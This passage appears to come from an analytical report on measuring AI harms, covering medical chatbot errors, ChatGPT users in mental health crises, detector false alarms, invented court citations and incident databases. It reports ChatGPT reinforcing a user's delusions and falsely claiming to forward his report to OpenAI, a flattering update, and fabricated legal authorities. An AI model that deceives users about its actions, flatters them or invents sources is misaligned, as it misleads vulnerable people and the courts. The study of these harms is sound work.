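
### Do people check?

Bean and colleagues' results give little support to the argument, sometimes made by companies and users, that most AI errors are harmless because people check important answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so their answers were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions.

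On average, the models made about 1.46 wrong suggestions per conversation, and participants listed about 0.82 wrong conditions. If they got all of these from the models, they accepted 56% of the wrong suggestions and 69% of the correct ones. Some of the wrong conditions were probably the participants' own ideas, so 56% is an upper limit. It also measures what people believed, and they might have acted on fewer of the wrong suggestions.

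Doctors don't always check AI advice well either. In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues asked 101 American doctors to write plans for some of the study's test cases. Doctors with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those using conventional resources. But they often left out good recommendations, and they would have scored higher if they had included all of the model's recommendations.

Survey evidence on what people do with real health advice is limited. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 85% of pregnant women had used Google for information about pregnancy. More than 80% said that what they found online had a medium to very high influence on their decisions, but only 42% had checked it with their doctor. The survey covered all online information, not just AI, and doesn't show how many women skipped an appointment because of what they read. Bean and colleagues cite surveys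 in which one in six American adults asked chatbots for health information at least once a month, but this figure doesn't show how many followed the advice.

Checking an Overview's sources may not help much. Few people click on the links, and Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between an Overview's accuracy and how well its sources supported it. Overviews with no sources scored about as well as the rest. Overviews without sources were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%), although this pattern was weaker for short questions. A reader who does open a source will probably check what the Overview included rather than look for what it left out.

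Chatbots also don't reliably signal when they might be wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23 cases where they under-triaged an emergency. But 95.6% of all their confidence ratings were high, so even if confidence were unrelated to accuracy, there would be about a 36% chance of all 23 being high. The ratings were useless as a warning, but there is no sign that they were higher for errors.

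People may still be more likely to follow errors that sound confident or plausible. One participant in Bean and colleagues' study explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Agnoli and colleagues cite research in which people trusted answers more if they included citations. Wu and colleagues worry that people stop looking for errors in a system that is usually right. The idea is plausible but unproven, because none of these studies varied how confident the advice sounded while keeping its content the same.

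If people act on serious errors more often than trivial ones, average figures will underestimate the harm. For example, half of a chatbot's errors might cost $1 when someone acts on them, and the other half $1,000. If people act on 30% of both kinds, the expected harm is about $150 per error. If they act on 10% of the trivial errors and 50% of the serious ones, they still act on 30% of errors overall, but the expected harm is about $250 per error. To estimate harm properly, researchers would need to measure the share of errors people act on at each level of severity.

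### Compared with a doctor, or with nobody

Doctors make serious mistakes too. Wu and colleagues tested doctors and AI systems on the same cases, and even with AI assistance, the doctors scored lower than many of the AI systems did alone. But these were general doctors writing plans for cases that would normally go to a specialist, and they couldn't examine the patient or ask questions. The scoring also rewarded long, complete plans, which an AI system can write more easily than a busy doctor can. A better score doesn't prove that patients would be healthier under the AI system's plans.

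The study therefore doesn't give a rate of misdiagnosis for doctors in ordinary practice. Any such rate is uncertain because researchers can count a missed illness only if somebody discovers it later. The rate also depends on the unit used, and will be much lower per appointment than per patient per year. Doctors also disagree about what counts as an error. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a doctor to judge 15 disputed triage answers, the doctor's view of the right urgency matched the official answer key in only six, an error rate of 60% by that key. These cases were deliberately difficult. Experts can agree much more closely, and in Wu and colleagues' study the three doctors gave similar ratings to 95.5% of the actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate.

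Many people who ask a chatbot about their health would not otherwise have seen a doctor, perhaps because they couldn't afford one or get an appointment. Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing could lead to severe harm in 37% of their test cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst AI system. An incomplete answer may still help someone who would otherwise have done nothing, but false reassurance can make things worse if it stops them from seeking help later. Draelos and colleagues mention unverified reports that ChatGPT's advice led one man to go to hospital with a life-threatening muscle condition and reassured another who was having a minor stroke.

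Whether a medical chatbot reduces harm overall therefore depends partly on what its users would otherwise have done. Suppose its advice could lead to severe harm in 10% of cases, compared with 2% for a doctor's advice and 37% for doing nothing. If all its users would otherwise have seen a doctor, the chatbot would make severe harm five times as common. If more than about 23% of them would have done nothing and the rest would have seen a doctor, it would reduce severe harm overall. That threshold would be much higher for minor symptoms, because doing nothing about a sore throat is rarely dangerous.

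People without a chatbot can also search the internet or rely on what they already know. Bean and colleagues' control group mostly did this, and performed at least as well as the people using AI. Comparing chatbots with internet search is becoming harder, because a Google search for health information now usually produces an AI answer too.

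## ChatGPT users in a mental health crisis

Some people who ask a chatbot for help instead of seeing a doctor are in a mental health crisis. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the percentages of ChatGPT users and messages that show signs of such a crisis. The totals in the third column are based on the about 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

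| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The user figure for suicide covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

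OpenAI described conversations about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as "extremely rare". Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people and called the results "disturbingly large in absolute terms". Jason Nagata, a professor who studies technology use among young adults, said that 0.07% of hundreds of millions of users "actually can be quite a few people", according to a BBC story republished by MyJoyOnline. OpenAI also told the BBC that the small percentage amounted to a meaningful number of people.

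The three totals can't simply be added, because one user can show several kinds of signs. Platformer wrote that "millions" of people a week were sending messages that suggested emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. The combined number is 2.4 million if no user is in both groups, but only 1.2 million if the groups are the same people.

### Distress, bad responses and harm

The figure of 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning measures exposure to possible errors, not errors themselves, because ChatGPT could respond badly in any of their conversations. Discussion of OpenAI's figures often confused four quantities, only one of which OpenAI had estimated in absolute terms.

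| Quantity | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Users in distress | OpenAI's weekly estimates |
| Bad responses to them | A relative fall of about 65%, with no starting rate for ordinary use |
| Harm that followed | Individual cases, with no reliable total |
| Harm that ChatGPT caused | Disputed in court, with no reliable total |

The BBC story included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07% figure, although OpenAI had counted them separately, and then went on to describe lawsuits over deaths. A reader could conclude that ChatGPT had harmed hundreds of thousands of people.

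OpenAI said that responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards about 65% less often after its October update. Like the "doubled" risk in the 1995 pill warning, the 65% figure compares two rates without giving either. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million users had one such conversation a week, ChatGPT would fall short in 84,000 of them in the first case and 4,200 in the second. OpenAI's standards also cover less serious faults, so the rate doesn't show how many responses were dangerous.

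Experts do not always agree on which responses are bad. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to grade more than 1,800 responses, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

A person can come to harm after talking to a chatbot without the chatbot having caused it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, and who later died. Judging whether the chatbot caused her death would require knowing whether she would otherwise have told someone who could have helped. A chatbot could do harm by keeping a user from telling such a person, even if nothing it wrote was false.

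The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denies responsibility and said that he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he started using ChatGPT, according to PolitiFact. Earlier risk factors make the cause harder to establish, but they don't rule ChatGPT out, because a bad response is most likely to harm people already at risk.

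### False alarms when the condition is rare

Even the number of users in distress is hard to measure. OpenAI uses software to flag conversations, and any such detector makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of affected users that it flags, and its specificity is the share of unaffected users that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, and that 0.07% of users really do show signs of psychosis or mania. Among 1 million users, it would produce these results:

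| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Showing signs | 700 | 630 |
| Not showing signs | 999,300 | 999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,629 |

The detector flags 0.16% of users, more than twice the true share, and only 39% of those it flags are in crisis. Unaffected users outnumber affected ones by more than 1,400 to one, so wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of them produces more false flags than correct ones.

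The problem is worse for messages than for users. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector is as accurate on messages as on users, only about 8% of the messages it flags are true cases. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, where it compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

A detector with 99.9% specificity would flag about 0.1% of users even if none were affected. OpenAI's reported figure is lower, at 0.07%, so its detection must be more specific than that, or the company must have corrected for false alarms. The post gives neither sensitivity nor specificity. If 0.07% is the share of users flagged, the true number of affected users depends heavily on both.

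| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share, if 0.07% are flagged | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.95% | 0.022% | 178,000 |
| 90% | 99.99% | 0.067% | 533,000 |
| 50% | 99.99% | 0.120% | 960,000 |

A change of 0.04 percentage points in specificity triples the estimate. Critics correctly multiplied 0.07% by 800 million, but the result, 560,000, looks much more precise than it is. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could significantly affect its figures, and that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

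False alarms also create work. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature can notify someone the user has chosen, but trained staff at OpenAI review the flagged conversation first. If the imaginary detector ran on all 800 million users, it would flag about 1.3 million a week, 800,000 of them wrongly. Checking all 1.3 million at five minutes each would take about 2,700 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that couldn't keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. A company planning such a team needs to know the count far more than the percentage.

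A less sensitive detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more people. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that can alert parents to dangerous conversations. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that testers from the institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, but received no alerts from these accounts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) puts the total for the alert tests at two alerts from 450 prompts.

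It is better to count missed crises by account than by prompt, because one conversation contains many prompts and a parent needs only one alert. Two alerts in 450 prompts therefore doesn't mean that the system missed more than 99% of crises. Even if the system alerted parents in only one case in five, the chance of no alerts from 13 accounts would be about 5%, so it seems to have missed most of these cases.

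OpenAI objected that linking a teenager's account to a parent's can take hours to take effect, and that most of the tests might have finished before then. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026) reports. If OpenAI is right, the tests provide little evidence about accounts linked for longer, although a teenager could also be in crisis on the first day after linking.

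### Comparison with the general population

A baseline would help show whether OpenAI's figures are high. Platformer cites a survey that found 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is 84 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but the survey covers a year and OpenAI's figure a week.

The survey's figure implies a range of weekly rates. If each of these young adults had such thoughts in only one week of the year, the average weekly rate would be 0.24%. If they all had them every week, it would be 12.6%. OpenAI's 0.15% is below this range.

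The comparison gives no sign that ChatGPT users are unusually suicidal, but it is too rough to rule that out or to show that they are less suicidal than other people. OpenAI looked for signs of planning or intent, which are rarer than serious thoughts of suicide, and could find them only in people who had revealed them to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's users also live all over the world, and many are over 25.

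A total can be much larger when it covers a longer period. If the same 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly total would also be 1.2 million, but if they were different people every week, it would be 62 million.

*Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense* (Masley, 2025) provides a rough baseline for psychosis and mania. It puts the number of people with schizophrenia at 24 million worldwide and the number with bipolar disorder at 40 million, together about 0.8% of the world's population. If the same share of ChatGPT's users had one of these conditions, that would be 6.4 million people. OpenAI's figure of 560,000 is about a tenth of that.

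These rates also cover different time periods. A person with bipolar disorder may not be manic in a given week, and people without either condition can also have psychotic symptoms. An ideal baseline would be the share of people who show signs of psychosis or mania in a week of ordinary messages to friends, but nobody seems to have measured that.

### Whether any vast user base would show the same

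A few months before OpenAI released its estimates, Masley argued that stories about delusional chatbot users were to be expected for a product with a billion weekly users. By his rough estimate, one person in 444 is especially prone to religious delusions, so about 2.25 million such people use chatbots every week. He assumed, based on a news article, that 10,000 people had come to believe a chatbot was God, which would be one user in 100,000. The number of such stories rose in April and May 2025, but the number of ChatGPT users had roughly doubled around then.

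Masley argues that YouTube and energy drinks also feature in some people's delusions, and nobody blames the companies. He adds that people drawn to mysticism or conspiracy theories could easily find encouragement through Google, and that stricter safeguards would restrict everyone else.

A very large group will contain many people in crisis, whatever product its members use. This is a good argument against treating the totals as evidence of harm, but the totals don't show that chatbots are harmless either. If ChatGPT had caused or worsened a tenth of the 560,000 cases, nobody could tell from the total that it had harmed 56,000 people a week.

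The comparison with energy drinks also leaves out how a chatbot responds. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Steven Adler (2025), who used to lead safety work at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a man named Allan Brooks. He writes that ChatGPT built up Brooks's belief that the fate of the world was in his hands. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. When Brooks realised what had happened and tried to report it, ChatGPT falsely claimed that it was passing the conversation to OpenAI for review.

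Masley says a user has to work hard to get ChatGPT to make wild claims. One conversation isn't enough to tell how often it makes them, but OpenAI's tests show that the company could do a lot about it. In difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and delusions, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 27% of the time, and the October version 92%. An energy drink maker has no comparable way to change what its product does to someone who is losing touch with reality.

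Masley's worry about restrictions still matters, because safeguards affect people who don't need them. The imaginary detector described earlier would wrongly flag 800,000 people a week. Offering each of them a helpline number would be a minor nuisance, but ending their conversations or alerting their relatives could harm them. Nagata notes that AI can broaden access to mental health support, so driving distressed users away could leave some with nobody to talk to.

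### Estimating the bad responses

Mengesha and colleagues, whose totals for the United States appeared earlier as an example of a falling rate and a rising count, first looked for a direct measurement of bad responses and found none. They combined partial sources instead:

1. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025.
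2. They took the 18% or so who live in the United States, and scaled up to include other companies' chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
3. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, which comes to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. They assumed that ChatGPT's default model responded badly in 60% of them until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, and that other chatbots did the same.

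Applying these shares gives their totals of 2.4 million and 4 million bad responses. (Databases of incidents reported in the news, which they used to set a minimum, were too sparse to affect these totals.)

They then classified the trend by whether exposure and harm per conversation were rising or falling.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
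| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

An escalating risk warrants an urgent response, possibly including regulation. A concentrating risk affects fewer people but harms them more severely, so those who remain exposed need protection. A mitigating risk needs close monitoring in case the safeguards stop working, and a receding one may need no new measures. If the evidence can't establish both trends, the risk is unclassifiable, as Mengesha and colleagues found for cyberattacks and deepfake scams.

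Mengesha and colleagues found that the risk from chatbot conversations about self-harm was mitigating, with the 59% probability reported earlier. They calculated this probability by drawing random values around their estimates, allowing for errors of about a factor of two in the bad responses and 1.5 in the conversations. The risk was escalating in 10% of draws. The sizes of these possible errors were rough judgements.

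The labels describe direction and not scale. A mitigating risk can still do a large and growing amount of harm, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. They also acknowledge that comparing whole years hides any rise and fall within a year, which matters a great deal here. If the number of users grew steadily during 2025, their assumptions imply roughly this pattern:

| Period | Relevant conversations | Assumed share with bad responses | Bad responses per month |
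|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 million | 60% | 200,000 |
| January–July 2025 | 5.3 million | 60% | 460,000 |
| August–September 2025 | 2.4 million | 20% | 240,000 |
| October–December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 120,000 |

By the end of 2025, the monthly count of bad responses was well below its 2024 average, but someone who saw only the annual totals would conclude that it was still growing.

### How far test failures apply to real conversations

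That pattern depends on failure rates from deliberately difficult tests, which do not represent ordinary use, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), so the figures of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high. Mengesha and colleagues also wanted to count responses that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, but a response could fail OpenAI's tests for a lesser fault.

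The trend would be the same if the tests exaggerated every model's failures by the same factor. If the true rates were all a tenth as high, the number of bad responses would still rise, from 240,000 in 2024 to 400,000 in 2025, and the rate would still fall by nearly half. OpenAI's figures allow a partial check, because the company also estimated how much its October update had improved responses in real conversations.

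| Topic | Fall in failures on difficult tests | Fall in failures in real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 94% | about 80% |

For suicide and self-harm, the test results agree well with the results from real conversations, which supports using the tests to estimate the trend. For the other topics, the tests made the improvement look larger than it was in real conversations. OpenAI had built those tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older model was bound to score poorly on them.

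The comparison with GPT-4o, the default model until August 2025, is less reassuring. Mengesha and colleagues assume a failure rate that falls by 87% from GPT-4o to the October version of GPT-5. But when OpenAI asked clinicians to grade both models' answers to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the October version gave only 52% fewer undesired answers. A 52% fall would take the rate from 60% to about 29%, rather than the assumed 8%. There would then have been about 430,000 bad responses a month at the end of 2025, nearly as many per month as in the first half of the year. The overall rate for 2025 would be about 41%, still lower than in 2024, so the risk would remain mitigating. It is much less certain that the monthly count fell.

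Two other assumptions could mislead. OpenAI published the 0.15% only once, in October 2025, so applying it to both years assumes that conversations grew exactly as fast as users. Using ChatGPT as a guide to other companies' chatbots also became less reliable as its share of use fell from around 80% to 60% over the period. Chatbots that play characters are popular with teenagers, and their makers design them to agree with users, so their failure rates could be very different.

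### Newer figures and evidence of cause

Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish updated figures within a year, but OpenAI seems not to have released a new estimate of how many users are in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026. At unchanged rates, the totals would have risen to 630,000 and 1.35 million. OpenAI also published its first report on teenagers in October 2026. They spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% used it for over three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Neither figure measures how many teenagers were in distress.

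More recent figures on bad responses come mostly from difficult tests. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, again without giving a starting rate. But the safety documentation for GPT-5.1 shows slightly worse results on mental health than the October version of GPT-5. By then, OpenAI had begun to supplement such tests with measurements of live conversations. In July 2026, OpenAI tested a new voice model and found fewer failures on self-harm than with the older voice mode (4%, down from 11%) but more on emotional reliance (18%, up from 12%).

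OpenAI also chose what to publish, and Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to release material that reflects well on them. The October figures also have few earlier figures to be compared with. OpenAI was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or distress when people first began having these disturbing conversations, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article reprinted by Khaleej Times. We therefore can't tell whether the share of users in distress rose in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT unusually flattering.

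There seems to be no published estimate of how many crises chatbots cause or prevent. OpenAI and researchers at MIT analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users in 2024, according to a New York Times article copied on the MIT Media Lab website. But a survey taken at one time can't separate the effect of using a chatbot from the reasons distressed people use one.

Counting suicides among users wouldn't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk. Suppose that one user in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, which is close to the worldwide rate. Among 800 million users, that would be 80,000 deaths a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 1%, it would cause or prevent 800 deaths a year. Either change would be hard to see in the total, and lawsuits would bring only the deaths it caused to public attention.

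OpenAI could get much closer to an answer by giving a safety update to a random group of users some weeks before everyone else. It would need a little over 2 million users in each group, together less than 1% of its users, to have a good chance of detecting a 10% fall in a weekly rate of 0.07%. It would also have to measure distress outside the conversations, for example with a survey, because an update could make people less willing to tell ChatGPT how they feel without making them feel better.

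## Invented citations in court filings: a count without a rate

When a chatbot invents a court case and someone cites it to a judge, the error may end up in a public record. Lawyers and litigants cite earlier decisions to show what the law is, so an invented one can mislead the court, and it wastes the time of everyone who tries to look it up. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the database *AI Hallucination Cases* in April 2025 to find out whether these invented cases were a problem. It collects court decisions that deal with them.

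Charlotin counts a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a fake citation. An accusation from the other side is not enough, although he makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. He doesn't try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

The number of decisions in Charlotin's database grew from 129 in about May 2025 (The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*) to 2,334 in November 2026 (Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). When the total was 712, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, said that it "just is metastasizing in size" (Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). When it was more than three times as large, Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that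 many cases, all things considered."

A running total can only rise, so it doesn't show whether the problem is still getting worse. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a study of how AI models handle missing legal authorities, cites an October total of 2,203 cases as evidence of continued growth. But Robert reports that the number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, and stood at 117 a little over halfway through the last quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models.

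Part of the fall may be due to the delay in finding decisions. About 940 of the decisions now in the database date from before 2026, but Charlotin had found only 712 by around the end of 2025. He will probably find more from the recent quarters too.

Most of the people who file these citations have no lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American decisions in the database on 12 October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that self-represented plaintiffs brought only about 17% of federal civil cases after ChatGPT's release. The comparison is loose, because the database also covers state courts, where more people represent themselves. People without lawyers are also less able to check a citation, since many can't afford the commercial databases that lawyers use.

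### Three missing numbers

To turn the total into an error rate, we would need to know how many filings AI helped to write, how many invented citations went unrecorded, and how often people miscited cases before they had AI.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 federal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The share containing AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Over roughly the same period, Vaquill's yearly count of American decisions involving lawyers rose from 4 to 361. Recorded errors therefore grew 90-fold, while the share of complaints with AI text grew 18-fold. Lawyers may have become more careless, but judges and opponents had also learned to look for fakes, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

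Many invented citations never reach the database. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, points out that people probably miss many of them, that judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find. The count also depends on the rules for inclusion. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reaches 100 British cases by including suspected ones as well as confirmed ones.

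The human baseline is mostly anecdotal. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) write that invented citations existed before AI but were rare, and give an example from 2009. Their citation-checking software also found more than ten human typos in briefs written before ChatGPT, though a typo in a page number is much less serious than an invented case. The researchers weren't trying to measure how common either was.

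Scientific papers are easier to audit because so many are public. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were invented. That is 0.13% of the references checked, but the audit also covered other years, so the rate for 2025 alone must be higher.

A similar audit of court filings would need a very accurate checker. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers were invented. The corrected figure was about 0.14%, and the other references had been flagged because of mistakes in extracting and classifying them. When Liu and colleagues planted errors in legal briefs, GPT-5 found 84% of them, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained one. About a quarter of the citations in that test were wrong. Errors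 are presumably rarer in real filings, so a larger share of the flags there would be false alarms.

### A rough range for federal civil cases

We can still estimate a range for American federal civil courts, using four assumptions:

1. People file about 151,000 cases a year. This is Cohen-Sasson's quarterly average since ChatGPT's release, multiplied by four, and it excludes prisoners' petitions.
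2. AI helps to write filings in 18% to 80% of these cases. The lower figure is Shah and Levy's for complaints. The upper one is a guess based on surveys described by Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work, and 96% of law students on summer jobs said they used AI there. But surveys count users, not filings.
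3. The database gains about 500 decisions a year from these courts. At the 2026 pace it will gain roughly 1,000 from the whole United States, and the estimate assumes that half concern federal civil cases.
4. Between a tenth and all of the affected cases reach the database. This is also a guess.

| | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Federal civil cases a year | 151,000 | 151,000 |
| Share with AI-assisted filings | 80% | 18% |
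| AI-assisted cases | 121,000 | 27,000 |
| Recorded cases with invented citations | 500 | 500 |
| Share of affected cases recorded | 100% | 10% |
| All cases with invented citations | 500 | 5,000 |
| Share of AI-assisted cases affected | 0.4% | 18% |

The same 500 decisions could mean that invented citations appeared in as few as one in 240 AI-assisted cases or as many as nearly one in five. The highest rate is about 44 times the lowest, and the true rate could fall outside this range if the guesses are wrong.

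Tests of the models don't narrow the range much. Liu and colleagues asked eight versions of ChatGPT to write legal documents like those that had got people into trouble, and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-3.5 invented around 25% of its citations, a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o invented 1.23%, and GPT-5.1 invented 6.57%. If errors are independent, a document with ten citations has a 12% chance of containing an invented one at GPT-4o's rate and a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's.

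If everyone filed such documents unchecked, the true rate could easily be near the top of the range or above it. A much lower rate would suggest that people usually check their citations, use tools that search real cases, or file documents that cite few cases. The test ended with a model from late 2025, so it can't show whether better models explain the fall in 2026, as Charlotin believes. People may also be making errors that are harder to notice, such as citing a real case for a point it doesn't support.

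### Errors that people acted on

Studies of medical chatbots have to estimate how many wrong answers people follow. In nearly every case in Charlotin's database, someone relied on the invented material, usually by filing it in court. The database omits invented citations that users catch before filing, so the share of all invented citations that people rely on could be lower.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. Two lawyers filed a document citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, the judge punished the lawyers and their firm, largely for refusing to admit the mistake. He fined them $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

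In *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v LeTennier* (Fisher, 2026), a New York appeal over a foreclosed home, the homeowner's lawyer cited at least 23 invented cases in five filings, more than half of them after the bank had pointed out the problem. In his defence, he estimated that 90% of his citations were accurate. The court called this "simply unacceptable by any measure of candor to any court" and fined him $5,000 for the fabricated citations.

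The court also found invented cases in one of the homeowner's earlier motions, which had succeeded. The court didn't say in its opinion whether those cases influenced the earlier ruling. Judges can also introduce such errors, and a few entries in the database list a judge as the AI user.

Courts can punish a single invented citation however rare such errors are, because a lawyer who signs a filing vouches for it and must first make reasonable inquiries. Getting the other citations right doesn't satisfy that duty. Each fake wastes the other side's time and the court's, even if it states the law correctly. Lawyers can avoid nearly all of this harm by looking up every case before filing, so there is little reason to tolerate even a low error rate. Courts also use fines to deter other lawyers.

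Penalties vary widely, and some courts impose none. Of two cases Fisher cites with three invented authorities each, one ended in a warning and the other in a $500 penalty. Lawyers in a third case had to pay $31,100 over nine incorrect citations, two of them to authorities that didn't exist. Admitting the error early often helps. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a federal appeals court that merely reminded a lawyer to be careful, over the objections of a judge who had found "an astonishing number" of bad citations. Vaquill found a professional sanction recorded for only 116 of the 587 American decisions involving lawyers.

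The rate matters more to people who write rules for everyone, since a new requirement also burdens careful filers. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A federal appeals court considered but decided against a rule requiring filers to certify how they had used AI. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal to make courts report all AI-related sanctions to a central office. Such reporting would improve the count, but calculating a rate would still require the number of AI-assisted filings.

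### Databases of AI incidents

General databases of AI incidents have the same problem on a larger scale. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm, and the OECD's monitor groups news stories about AI incidents and hazards. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined these two with a third database and found 9,001 separate incidents since 2016. The companies involved had themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that the researchers could match to company filings, so the record depends heavily on what outsiders notice.

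Journalists tend to cover dramatic failures and ignore minor ones. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that the AI Incident Database therefore shows patterns of reporting, not how often harm occurs. One report can also prompt another. After the database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", the Guardian covered the blog post as a study, under the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

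Even percentages calculated from a database can mislead. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public records of problems with AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answering questions. Real harm occurred in 38% of the records. But the registry mixes actual failures with weaknesses that researchers found and reported before anyone was hurt:

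| How the problem came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks, attempted attacks and accidental failures | 202 | 179 |
| Researchers' reports and demonstrations | 285 | 5 |

If researchers published twice as many demonstrations, the share with real harm would fall sharply, even though agents would be no safer. Kumar and colleagues therefore decline to estimate failure rates. They note that NASA likewise says its voluntary system for reporting aviation incidents can't show how often problems occur.

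### Dividing incidents by use

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) try to supply the missing denominator in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents. They compare an index of incidents with an index of how much people use advanced AI, and find that use is growing faster than recorded incidents. This is encouraging, but they caution that both indices have biases, and they test how much the result depends on which data series they included.

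The ratio they calculate combines two quantities:

**Recorded incidents ÷ use = harmful incidents per use × share of incidents recorded**

Suppose use triples while recorded incidents double. The ratio of recorded incidents to use falls by a third. Each use of AI may have become a third less likely to cause an incident, or the risk may be unchanged while the share of incidents that anyone records has dropped from 3% to 2% because journalists have lost interest. The ratio would be the same in either case. Severity may also change, and Trout and colleagues warn that the worst incidents seem to be getting worse, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

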